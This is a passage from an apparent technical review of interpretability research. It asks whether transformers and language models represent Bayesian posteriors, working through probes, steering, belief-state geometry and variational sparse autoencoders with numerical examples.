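to the residual stream, where the sum runs over the positions s up to and including d. The vector v_s depends on the activation at position s, and A_{d,s} is the attention weight, which can't be negative. In the first layer, the activation at s contains information about only one token and its position. Each token's contribution must therefore be worked out without regard to the others, whereas in Bayes' rule the effect of a symbol depends on what the observer already believes.

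Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what a first layer could do under this constraint. If S_d is the current hidden state and z_s is the symbol at position s, the constrained belief is

P(S_d) + Σ [P(S_d | z_s) − P(S_d)]

For each symbol, attention adds the shift in belief that the symbol would cause if it were the only one observed.

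In the two-state process, the constrained sum overshoots the exact posterior. After two x's, the second x on its own would raise the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.727, a shift of 0.227, and the first on its own would raise it to 0.682, a shift of 0.182. Adding both shifts to 0.5 gives 0.909, while the exact posterior is 0.851. After a third x, the sum is 1.055, which is not a valid probability, and the exact posterior is 0.905. Under Bayes' rule, further evidence for A moves the belief less and less as it nears certainty, but the sum doesn't reduce the shifts in this way.

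In this example, each shift is 0.8 times the size of the one after it, because a 10% chance of switching erases a fifth of the evidence at every step. For Mess3 the factor is 1 − 3p, where p is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In one-layer transformers trained on variants of Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention weights fell with distance at about this rate, almost regardless of which letters were in the sequence. The activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched the constrained formula and differed visibly from the exact one. The layer's small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into approximately the correct belief geometry.

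The formula also predicts when a single attention head should fail, which could not be predicted from a loose resemblance between pictures. If p is greater than one third, the process usually leaves its state, and 1 − 3p is negative. A letter from one step ago should then count as evidence against its own state, a letter from two steps ago as evidence for it, and so on. Attention weights can't alternate in sign, so a single head shouldn't be able to compute the sum. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head models predicted worse on such processes and had a distorted belief geometry. Models with a second head, which contributed vectors in the opposite direction, recovered the correct shape.

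The match was close when each state emitted its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, but it weakened outside that range, and the original Mess3 experiment used 85%. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for how the feed-forward network turns the approximation into something close to a posterior.

### Several hidden processes at once

A belief over three states takes only two dimensions, because the three probabilities sum to one. Text depends on many hidden variables, such as topic, tone and who is speaking, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief over all of them takes 242 dimensions. A separate belief about each variable takes two dimensions, or 5 × 2 = 10 in total.

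The ten numbers are enough if the variables are independent given the symbols so far, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. Otherwise they lose information. Suppose two switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability. The separate beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as they could be for two unrelated switches, so you can't tell from them that the switches always match.

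Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which kind of representation transformers learn. They ran three versions of Mess3 alongside two processes of a more general type whose beliefs also vary in two dimensions. At each step they combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens. A token such as "347" gives no sign that it has five parts, so the network could infer them only from statistical patterns in the sequences.

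Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By this measure, the factored representation would take 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so its result alone wouldn't show that a network with room for both would use the factored one. But networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The beliefs about different processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

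In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and because that doubt applies to all five parts together, the beliefs about them become correlated. Representing the beliefs separately therefore loses information. Surprisingly, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions to recover the lost information when there was a lot of noise, but stayed near the factored form when there was little. Training therefore seems to favour separate beliefs even when they are somewhat less accurate.

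The experiment establishes how the network arranges the information, but it is weaker evidence on whether that information is a belief rather than a prediction. In all five processes, as in the original Mess3 experiment, beliefs correspond one-to-one with the probabilities of the process's next output.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this to processes that influence each other. They modelled agents as simple machines with hidden states, where each agent's output is another's input. They proved that an observer who sees all the messages, and whose initial beliefs about the agents are independent, can keep a separate belief about each agent indefinitely, however much the agents interact. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages round a ring. The belief about each agent covered nine possibilities, so beliefs about five agents need 9⁵ −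 1 = 59,048 dimensions jointly and 5 × 8 = 40 separately. Many of those dimensions hardly vary in practice, and the exact joint beliefs about five agents needed 124 dimensions to cover 95% of their variation. The transformer's activations needed far fewer, within one dimension of the number that separate beliefs needed to cover the same share.

Hiding some of the messages made prediction harder and the representation larger. If an observer can't see what one agent told another, the second agent's reply is evidence about both, so the observer's beliefs about each agent depend on its beliefs about the other. For one pair of agents, the exact belief needed 8 dimensions when all the messages were visible and about 22 when one agent's messages were hidden. The trained networks averaged 16 and 27 dimensions by the 95% measure. These numbers varied considerably between runs, but the number was higher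 with hidden messages in all ten comparisons. The number of dimensions a concept needs can therefore depend on what else is in the network's input.

### The whole history is a sufficient statistic too

Finding a belief state in a network sounds like finding something the network worked out. The formal definition is less demanding. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) define a belief state as any function b of the past symbols that satisfies

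E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | all past symbols]

for every (bounded) quantity f that one might want to predict. Statisticians call such a function a sufficient statistic: once an observer knows b, the rest of the past adds nothing.

The complete list of past symbols trivially satisfies this definition, as does any activation from which someone could reconstruct the list. Transformers can access earlier tokens through attention, so, as Teoh and colleagues note, training on next-token prediction doesn't force them to compress the past into one vector. The network doesn't even need to store the distinction between "01" and "10" in the earlier example at any one position, because it can retrieve the bits through attention. Since the input alone determines the posterior, the interesting claims are that a linear map is enough to recover it from the activations, that the posterior occupies few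 dimensions, and that the network uses it.

The first of these needs a comparison with simpler inputs. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state hidden Markov models until their predictions were nearly optimal. He then fitted linear probes to predict the exact beliefs from the trained transformers' activations, from the activations of an identical untrained network, and from a list of the last four symbols. The table gives the probes' errors as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another and equal 0 for a perfect match.

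| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference to how well linear probes worked, and probes on the raw symbols did at least as well as probes on the network. For these processes, a successful linear probe is therefore no evidence that the network learned to compute a posterior.

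This seems to conflict with the original Mess3 result, where the geometry improved over training. A likely reason is that Mess3 has a longer memory. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, so the correct belief depends on a long run of symbols and how they interact. These beliefs form a finely detailed fractal, which is harder to learn than the beliefs for X's processes. Those processes stay in the same state between 25% and 70% of the time, and the four most recent symbols nearly determine the belief.

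Even for Mess3, the near-perfect picture is misleading. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to change the beliefs of the network from the 2024 study, but its output hardly moved. They fitted an ordinary regression to all 9,840 sequences of one to eight letters, used it to calculate which change in the activation should move the belief to a chosen point in the triangle, and made that change.

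The explanation is in the formula for the regression's weights. After a rotation that makes the directions in activation space uncorrelated, the weight on each direction is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. Imagine one direction with variance 5 and covariance 0.5, and another that barely varies, with variance 0.00001 and covariance 0.0001. The first gets a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 10, a hundred times as large. If λ/n is 0.1, the first weight stays at about 0.1 and the second drops to 0.001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance carried over 91% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. That direction helped to fit the fractal's details, but changing it had no noticeable effect on the output.

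With a suitable penalty (ridge regression), the probe's error was about forty times higher than the ordinary probe's, and its fractal was visibly distorted. But steering with this probe worked. The mean squared error between the network's output and the output implied by the chosen belief was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. A separate method that searches directly for directions with the right effect did about equally well and found a similar plane. The network therefore has a two-dimensional quantity that works roughly as a belief should, but it is coarser than the famous fractal picture suggests.

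Ehrlich and colleagues ran a similar test on a network trained on two interacting agents. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the part of the residual stream that represented that agent. The edit moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions. This comes close to meeting Haefner and colleagues' requirement that later computations be consistent with the encoded distribution. However, the edits didn't work for every process that Ehrlich and colleagues tried.

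These interventions measure only the effect on the next symbol, so they would also succeed if the edited quantity were a prediction rather than a belief about a hidden state. A belief should also affect what the network predicts several steps later. Balcells and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave six openly available language models, none trained for the purpose, sequences of 20,000 symbols from hidden Markov models. After enough symbols, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the three families of processes built to separate beliefs from predictions, this was better than the next-symbol probabilities could explain. They also changed the beliefs without changing the next-symbol prediction, and could still detect the change in later layers. It is unresolved whether such a change affects predictions further ahead.

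*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the method from an artificial sequence of 20,000 letters closer to ordinary language. A hidden process with eight states controls how the researchers steer a teacher model as it writes, and a student model then learns from the text. A ridge probe recovered the posterior over the eight states from the student's residual stream, though less accurately than an ideal observer would calculate it. Most of the probe's accuracy didn't depend on the student having learned how the states follow one another. A control model whose training text contained the eight states equally often came within about 0.08 of the student's R², because a long enough run of text in one state makes that state easy to recognise.

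## Evidence for posteriors in language models trained on text

Researchers have no exact belief state to look for when a language model reads ordinary text, so they have tried other approaches: working out mathematically what a model that predicts perfectly must contain, inferring a model's beliefs from its answers, giving it numbers from a known distribution, and searching its activations for triangles like those found in small networks.

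### From next-token prediction to log posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, argue mathematically that language models should represent posteriors. They assume that every text has a hidden combination of concept values, c, which might include its topic, its tense and the sense of "bank". Given c, the context x and the next token y are independent, so the context helps to predict the next token only by providing evidence about c. They also assume that the model predicts perfectly. Their theorem is that, under some further conditions, the activation h at the last layer is approximately

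h ≈ A log P(c | x) + b

Here log P(c | x) is a list with one entry for every possible combination c. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination c,

P(c | x, y) = P(c | x) P(y | c) / P(y | x)

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

log P(y | x) = log P(c | x) + log P(y | c) − log P(c | x, y)

The left side doesn't contain c, so the equation remains true if we average the right side over c. Liu and colleagues use the weights P(c | y) for this average. The softmax at the model's last layer provides another expression for the left side, h·g(y) − log Z, where g(y) is the learned vector for token y and Z is the softmax's denominator. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes Z and leaves

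h·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ [P(c | y) − P(c | y₀)] log P(c | x) + constant − error

The sum runs over all combinations c, and the error consists of the averages of log P(c | x, y). Each token gives one such equation. With as many suitable tokens as h has dimensions, one can solve the equations for h. The solution is the theorem's formula plus an error.

Suppose, for example, that "mud" can come next only if "bank" means a riverside, and "loan" only if it means a business. Either token would settle the sense, so the error is zero, and the equation becomes

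h·(g(mud) − g(loan)) = log [P(river | x) / P(money | x)] + constant

A fixed direction in activation space then carries the log odds of the river sense.

### Words that fit both senses

Most words can follow either sense of "bank". Suppose "water" has a probability of 4% under the river sense and 1% under the money sense, while "office" has a probability of 1% under the river sense and 4% under the money sense. For a model that predicts perfectly, the difference between the two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The table compares this difference with the one for "mud" and "loan", leaving out the constant.

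| P(river given the context) | Score of "mud" minus "loan" (the log odds) | Score of "water" minus "office" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.38 |

The log odds keep growing as the posterior approaches certainty, but the difference for the shared words levels off just below log 4, or 1.39, so the right-hand column can't be a linear function of the middle one. The last activation has to produce the right scores for all four words, so it can't be exactly linear in the log posterior.

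Liu and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty with ε, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely combination given the context and the next token. Their formula is exact when ε is zero. If the context leaves the sense open, ε can be zero only when the next token occurs with just one sense, as "mud" and "loan" do.

For small but nonzero ε, the proof adds two conditions. P(c | y) must hardly differ between the tokens in the proof, and swapping one of these next tokens for another must hardly change the posterior. The error is then at most about 2D|log ε| plus a small constant, where D is the total variation distance between P(c | y) and P(c | y₀), or half the sum of their absolute differences. But the same differences make up the matrix A, so shrinking them also shrinks the posterior's contribution to the activation. If two tokens are each equally likely under both senses of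 "bank", they add no error, but their scores carry no information about the sense. The bound therefore doesn't show that the error is small relative to the part of the activation that the theorem is meant to explain.

Liu and colleagues' check on real models is not reassuring. They trained probes for 27 concepts, rescaled the 27 outputs to sum to one, and treated the result as a posterior. The theorem needs ε to be near zero, but it was below 0.75 on only 5% of inputs. The 27 concepts aren't alternatives to each other, since a word can be both French and plural, so the large ε may be due more to this way of approximating the posterior than to the model. They also report that D|log ε| is small for every concept, at most 0.086, but |log ε| is only 0.29 here because ε is so large. With ε at 0.01 and the same D, that maximum would be 1.35.

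The size of the joint posterior is also a problem. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million joint values, while an activation may have only a few thousand dimensions. The formula can still hold, but nobody could solve it for the posterior, because many different posteriors would produce the same activation.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the joint posterior with a separate log posterior for each concept, which takes 40 numbers instead of a million. Its theorem requires the context alone to leave almost no doubt about any of the concepts, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a sentence in which the river sense has a probability of 0.6. A posterior would differ most from a definite feature in cases like this.

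The second theorem suggests a different way to train dictionaries. A value of zero in an ordinary sparse autoencoder means that a feature is absent, but if the values are log posteriors, it means that the concept is certain to be present, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the exponentials of the values, so that most concepts have a probability near zero.

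The most direct evidence for the original theorem comes from word pairs that differ in one respect, such as male and female or English and French. For each of 27 such contrasts, Liu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations and trained a classifier to tell the two sides apart. In several open-weight Pythia and Llama language models, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference vector for its own contrast and much less with the others. This held when they calculated the difference from one half of the pairs and trained the classifier on the other half. The theorem predicts this pattern, but so does the ordinary linear representation hypothesis, under which the direction could encode a feature's intensity instead of a posterior. The theorem also covers only the last layer, whereas most of the experiments that look for posteriors in language models use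 earlier layers.

### Steering as a change of prior

If activations were linear in log posteriors, adding a fixed vector to an activation would add a fixed amount to the log odds of a concept, whatever the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict how in-context examples and steering combine.

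In one of their tasks, the prompt contains sentences from financial news, each with the label "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The labels' meanings are consistently swapped. The model starts out expecting the usual meanings, and each example is evidence for the new ones. Bigelow and colleagues measure the probability that it gives the swapped label to a new sentence, and they take this to be its belief in the swapped meanings. Their formula is

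log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b is the prior log odds. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ and α determine how quickly their evidence accumulates. The last term, a·m, is the effect of adding a steering vector with strength m. The vector is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Since a·m doesn't depend on the examples, it acts like a change in b, and they interpret steering as a change of prior.

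With made-up values of b = −4, γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a = 1, an unsteered model needs 64 examples before the swapped label reaches a probability of 50%, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. Steering with a strength of 1 reduces this to 36, and a strength of −1 raises it to 100.

The main experiments used five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality traits and attitudes, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and used them to predict the answer probabilities at others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five sets. The correlation was 0.96 for the sentiment task and 0.98 for a model with 70 billion parameters. It was 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to express.

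The formula works only for moderate steering. At high steering strengths, the answers drift towards 50–50 even after many examples, which a change of prior would not explain. The formula also fits averages over 100 random sets of examples better than the raw data, and a close fit to averages is weak evidence about the model's state on any one prompt.

The formula's separation of prior and evidence follows from Bayes' rule, but its exponent doesn't. An observer who considers the examples independent and equally informative should add the same amount to the log odds for each one. In the made-up case, the first example adds 0.5 and the 64th adds only 0.03. Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples in this way because earlier studies found that language models' predictions improve as a power law in the number of examples.

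A more basic difficulty is that they infer the belief from behaviour, by setting the probability of the answer equal to the probability of the concept. The formula would also describe a network that adds up the strengths of several features and applies a softmax to the total, without representing a posterior. In the sentiment task, the steering vector might change what the model believes about the labels or only raise the scores of certain label words. A researcher could test this by steering the model and asking it to explain what "positive" means in the prompt, or to write a new sentence that fits the label. A change in belief should affect these answers too.

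### Reading numbers from a bell curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model trained on ordinary text, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a known normal distribution. The numbers all lay between 0 and 999, and the model has a single token for each, so its next-token probabilities are a forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast came close to the distribution that generated the list.

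As the distribution's mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations moved smoothly along a curve. They followed another curve when the standard deviation varied and the mean stayed fixed. Sarfati and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify which of nine means the distribution behind a list had. The probes were right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. A probe that separated two neighbouring means did worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction measures the mean over the whole range.

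The curvature affected steering. To move the forecast from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The forecast moved, but its standard deviation became much larger than the 100 they wanted. Moving the activation along the curve preserved the width better.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) considers the straight line between two activations that feed a softmax. At the midpoint, each word's log probability is the average of its values at the two ends, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "the" 0.19 and "Berlin" 0.01, and the other swaps the probabilities of the two cities. The midpoint gives about 0.24 to each city and 0.52 to "the", because this averaging favors words that fit both contexts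 over words that fit only one.

A person who considers the two contexts equally likely should instead average the probabilities themselves, which gives each city 0.405 and leaves "the" at 0.19. The midpoint between two confident activations therefore generally doesn't represent an even split of belief, and representing uncertainty correctly can require a curved path. Park and colleagues call this path the dual interpolation. They derive a similar steering method that reaches a target value on a probe while changing the output distribution as little as possible. When they used a probe to turn verbs into the third person in Google's Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to", while their method shifted it from "maintain" to "maintains".

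This doesn't fully explain the widening in the number experiment. For two exactly normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, averaging the log probabilities gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 224. With an ideal softmax layer, interpolating along a straight line would therefore have kept the standard deviation at 100. The extra width must come from something this calculation leaves out, such as forecasts whose tails aren't quite normal, or the rescaling that the model applies between its last activation and the output scores.

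### A posterior or a point estimate?

Sarfati and colleagues describe the curves as representations of posteriors. One would also expect the same forecasts and probe results if the model simply made point estimates of the list's mean and standard deviation and used them to predict the next number. A point estimate is a single best guess, with no record of how uncertain it is.

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse here. A standard deviation of 100 describes how much the numbers vary, and it would be 100 even if the model knew the mean exactly. The posterior for the mean describes what the model has yet to learn, and it narrows as the list grows. If the standard deviation is known to be 100 and the prior for the mean is flat, the posterior after n numbers has a standard deviation of 100/√n. A Bayesian forecast of the next number includes both sources of uncertainty, so its standard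 deviation is

√(100² + 100²/n)

A forecast from the point estimate leaves out the second term and always has a standard deviation of 100.

| Numbers read | Posterior s.d. for the mean | S.d. of the Bayesian forecast | Shift in the estimate if the next number is 300 above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 141.4 | 150 |
| 4 | 50 | 111.8 | 60 |
| 25 | 20 | 102.0 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100.5 | 3.0 |

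After 100 numbers, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 10, but the standard deviations of the two forecasts are 100.5 and 100, a difference of only half a percent. A language model's forecast is hardly accurate enough to reveal that difference. Probing for the mean doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because the model would contain an estimate of the mean under both.

Another experiment seems more promising. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched the mean to 700. The forecast's mean moved quickly, but its variance rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. They attribute the rise to the model's uncertainty about the data. But a model with no such uncertainty might show the same rise if it estimated the mean and standard deviation from recent numbers. A window with 20 numbers from before the switch and 80 from after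 it has a standard deviation of about 189 because it covers both groups.

Shorter lists would make the forecasts easier to tell apart. After four numbers, the Bayesian forecast should be 12% wider than the one from a point estimate. But with so few numbers, the model may not have inferred that they are normally distributed or what their standard deviation is, and that could also widen its forecast.

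A better experiment would give the model two possible means and leave it unsure which applies. The prompt could contain many short blocks of numbers, each with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean chosen at random from 300 and 700. Suppose a new block starts with 480, which is closer to 300. Bayes' rule gives the lower mean a probability of 0.69. A model that uses the posterior should forecast two humps, with 69% of the probability around 300 and 31% around 700. A model that picks the likelier mean should forecast a single hump at 300, and one that averages the means should forecast a single hump at about 424. These forecasts differ far more than 100.5 and 100 do.

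Two humps would establish that the output reflects the posterior, but the experimenter would still have to find where the network represents it. The last column of the table suggests a way to do this. How far a new number should move the estimate of the mean depends on how much evidence came before, as well as on the estimate itself. The experimenter could compare lists of 4 and 100 numbers with the same average and spread, look for a part of the activation that reflects the posterior's width, and copy that part from the short list's activation into the long list's. The edit should change the forecast only slightly at first, but if the next number is 300 above the average, the model's estimate should then move by about 60 instead of 3.

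A successful edit would be strong evidence that the network carries a posterior and uses it to update. A failed edit would be harder to interpret unless it covered every earlier position, because the model might use attention to recover the posterior's width from the unedited positions.

### A search for triangles in Gemma

Experiments with numbers have known answers, but they don't show whether a model represents posteriors when it reads prose. To investigate this, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and other simplices like those in the small networks.

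Levinson started from the 16,384 directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for layer 20 and grouped directions that lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group he trained a small autoencoder that describes an activation as a weighted average of a few corner points, with weights that are positive and sum to one, like probabilities. He ignored groups with only two corners, since those would be indistinguishable from an ordinary linear feature. Thirteen groups remained, eleven with three corners and two with four. He checked the method on a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, and it recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

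Three features can produce a triangle without representing a probability distribution. One might fire on formal text, another on conversation and a third on instructions, with hardly any text falling between these types. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. To rule it out, he tested whether the corner weights predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. He ran the test separately on activations near the corners and in the interior, where a belief would be split between several possibilities.

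Three of the thirteen groups passed the test near the corners, and four passed the test in the interior. Two passed both, so five passed at least one. For comparison, Levinson divided the features into groups at random and kept the three groups that looked enough like simplices. According to a caption in the paper, one random group passed the interior test, but the results in the table show that none passed either test.

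Three random groups are too few for a convincing comparison. If random groups passed as often as the real ones, at 5 in 13, all three would still fail about 23% of the time. The test also favours the corner weights. Even if the text falls into three distinct kinds with no mixtures, the weights can distinguish all three, while a single feature can only separate its own kind from the other two. A fairer comparison would use all the features in the group together.

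Only one of the five successful groups also has support from steering. Its six features appear to concern grammatical person, with corners for the third, first and second person. Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner, and a separate language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The group scored 0.419, the highest of all, while the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. The other four successful groups weren't included in this test, because their corners lacked labels that the judge could apply reliably.

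The group for grammatical person is also a poor example of a posterior. It passed the predictive test near the corners but failed in the interior, where the corner weights beat the best single feature for only 16% of the tokens and had almost no predictive power. Most of the near-corner examples are at its second-person corner, yet the judge could seldom recognise them as second-person text. Steering worked mainly between the first and third person, which is good evidence of a contrast that affects the output, but a probability distribution should also work for intermediate values. The two groups that passed both predictive tests are more promising, and better labels for their corners would allow steering them too.

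### Ratings of a story

A reader's expectations about a story change from sentence to sentence. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tried to follow such changes in a language model. They stopped after each sentence and asked the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy the story was so far. They asked the same about sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. To turn the answer into a belief, they multiplied each possible rating i by its probability, added up the results and divided by ten:

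belief = (1/10) Σ i · P(rating = i)

In one story, the rating for happiness falls when the hero drops into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped below, and both changes reverse after he rescues them. Linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence predicted these ratings, even though the text that produced the activation contained no question about emotion. Steering with a vector for happiness shifted the whole sequence of ratings. Bigelow and colleagues also made low-dimensional maps of the ratings and the activations, and measured the distance between each pair of emotions on each map. The distances on the two maps correlated at 0.92, and a similar comparison for genres gave 0.89.

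The activations therefore contain information about a story's emotional tone, organised much like the model's answers. It is harder to say whether that information is a belief in the Bayesian sense, because an average rating combines the strength of an emotion with uncertainty about it. A model gets a belief of 0.5 for happiness if it is certain that a story deserves a 5, but also if it gives even odds to 0 and 10. Readers would have very different beliefs about what comes next in a story that is mildly cheerful throughout and in one that ends with a telegram bringing either wonderful or terrible news.

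The probes can't separate these cases, because Bigelow and colleagues trained them to predict the average. They also calibrated the probes' outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, using the model's own ratings rather than facts.

The model already gives a probability for each of the eleven ratings, so a first improvement would be to keep all eleven probabilities and train probes to predict the spread of the ratings as well as their average. The spread might still reflect uncertainty about how to use the scale, so questions with definite answers would be better, such as whether the telegram brings good news. A researcher could write many versions of the story, varying how strongly the clues favour good news, and test whether the probability a probe reads from the activation changes by the right amount as each clue appears.

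## Variational autoencoders and sampled features

The posteriors discussed so far, if they exist, are in the network's own activations. Other researchers have built a distribution into the tool they use to analyze those activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) maps each activation to one code, whereas a variational autoencoder (VAE) maps it to a distribution over codes and draws one at random, so two passes over the same activation can give different features.

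### Drawing a code at random

A VAE assumes that each activation x was generated from a code z. The code comes from a prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each entry. A decoder turns the code into a predicted activation, and x is that prediction plus normally distributed noise with variance γ.

Under this assumption, each activation has a posterior over the codes that could have produced it. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical, so a second network, the encoder, learns an approximation. For each entry of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The VAE then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

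z = μ + σε

The decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂. With γ fixed, and leaving out constants, the loss is

E[‖x − x̂‖²] / 2γ + ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

where E is the average over draws of ε. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior, and it pulls every μ towards 0 and every σ towards 1. The two terms conflict, because a code that matched the prior for every input would be pure noise.

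With the constants included, the loss is at least −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability density of the activation under the VAE's assumptions. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that the loss equals −log P(x) only when the encoder's distribution is the exact posterior. Training therefore pushes the encoder's distribution towards the posterior, as closely as a separate bell curve for each entry allows.

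The earlier example of the river's temperature fits this scheme. The prior had a mean of 10 degrees and a variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 4 read 16. If z is the number of prior standard deviations the temperature is above 10, the decoder computes 10 + 2z. With γ = 4, the loss is lowest at μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.5. In degrees, that is a mean of 13 and a variance of 2, the same result Bayes' rule gave.

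Training the encoder requires calculating how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss. Sampling z directly from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation provides no formula to differentiate. The reparameterisation trick is to draw ε first, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the weights, and then compute z = μ + σε, which can be differentiated with respect to μ and σ. If ε is 0.4, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises z by 0.004. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights.

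### How much a noisy code can carry

Noise limits how much one entry of the code can tell the decoder. If μ varies across tokens with variance Var(μ), and the noise has variance σ², the entry carries at most about

½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

nats. (A nat is a unit of information, and the answer to a fair yes-or-no question is worth 0.69 of them.) For Var(μ) = 1, the limit is 0.35 nats at σ² = 1, which is half a yes-or-no answer. At σ² = 0.01 it is 2.31 nats, enough to tell apart about ten equally likely values.

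Baker and Li (2025) start from this bound in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. A small dictionary might have one feature for cars, while a large one has a feature for each make. Because noise blurs the finest distinctions first, Baker and Li reasoned that it might push a dictionary towards general features without changing its size. In an earlier report on the project, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) had hoped instead that sampling and the KL term would make features move apart. They found that these additions degraded performance and didn't make the features more interpretable.

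### When the variance is fixed

Baker and Li's variational SAE is a Top-K SAE with a VAE's encoder. It samples z, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and decodes them. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence, plus a small term that revives unused features.

Public implementations fix σ at 1 by default. The KL divergence then reduces to

½ Σ (μᵢ² + 1 − 1 − log 1) = ½ Σ μᵢ²

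This is an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the scores. With the variance fixed, the code also skips the sampling step and sets z = μ, so the model is a deterministic Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty.

Baker and Li checked this on a single-layer language model. They trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on its 512-dimensional activations, with k = 256, and repeated each main configuration with 13 random seeds. The two supposedly identical methods at first gave clearly different results because of five implementation details that don't appear in the loss, such as the initial scale of the decoder's weights. With some of these details matched, the variational version explained 82.8% of the variance in the activations and the penalised SAE explained 84.6%. With all five matched, the difference was 0.03 percentage points. A comparison between a "variational" dictionary and an ordinary one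 can therefore easily measure differences in implementation rather than the effect of the variational method.

The L2 penalty also does not encourage general features. If one feature carries a component of size 2, the sum of squares is 4. Splitting that component between two features with the same direction, each carrying 1, reduces the sum to 2, so the penalty favours duplicates.

### Noise before a ranking

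An ordinary Top-K SAE explained 0.900 of the variance. The version with sampling and a learned σ explained 0.329 with β at 0.0001, and none once β reached 0.01. Removing the KL term raised 0.329 only to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the drop from 0.900. Baker and Li attribute the rest of the drop to sampling.

As with paraphrases, the problem occurs at the Top-K cutoff. In the toy SAE from earlier, river was the last feature selected, with a score of 1.4, just above rain at 1.3. If each score receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, rain ranks above river on about 36% of passes.

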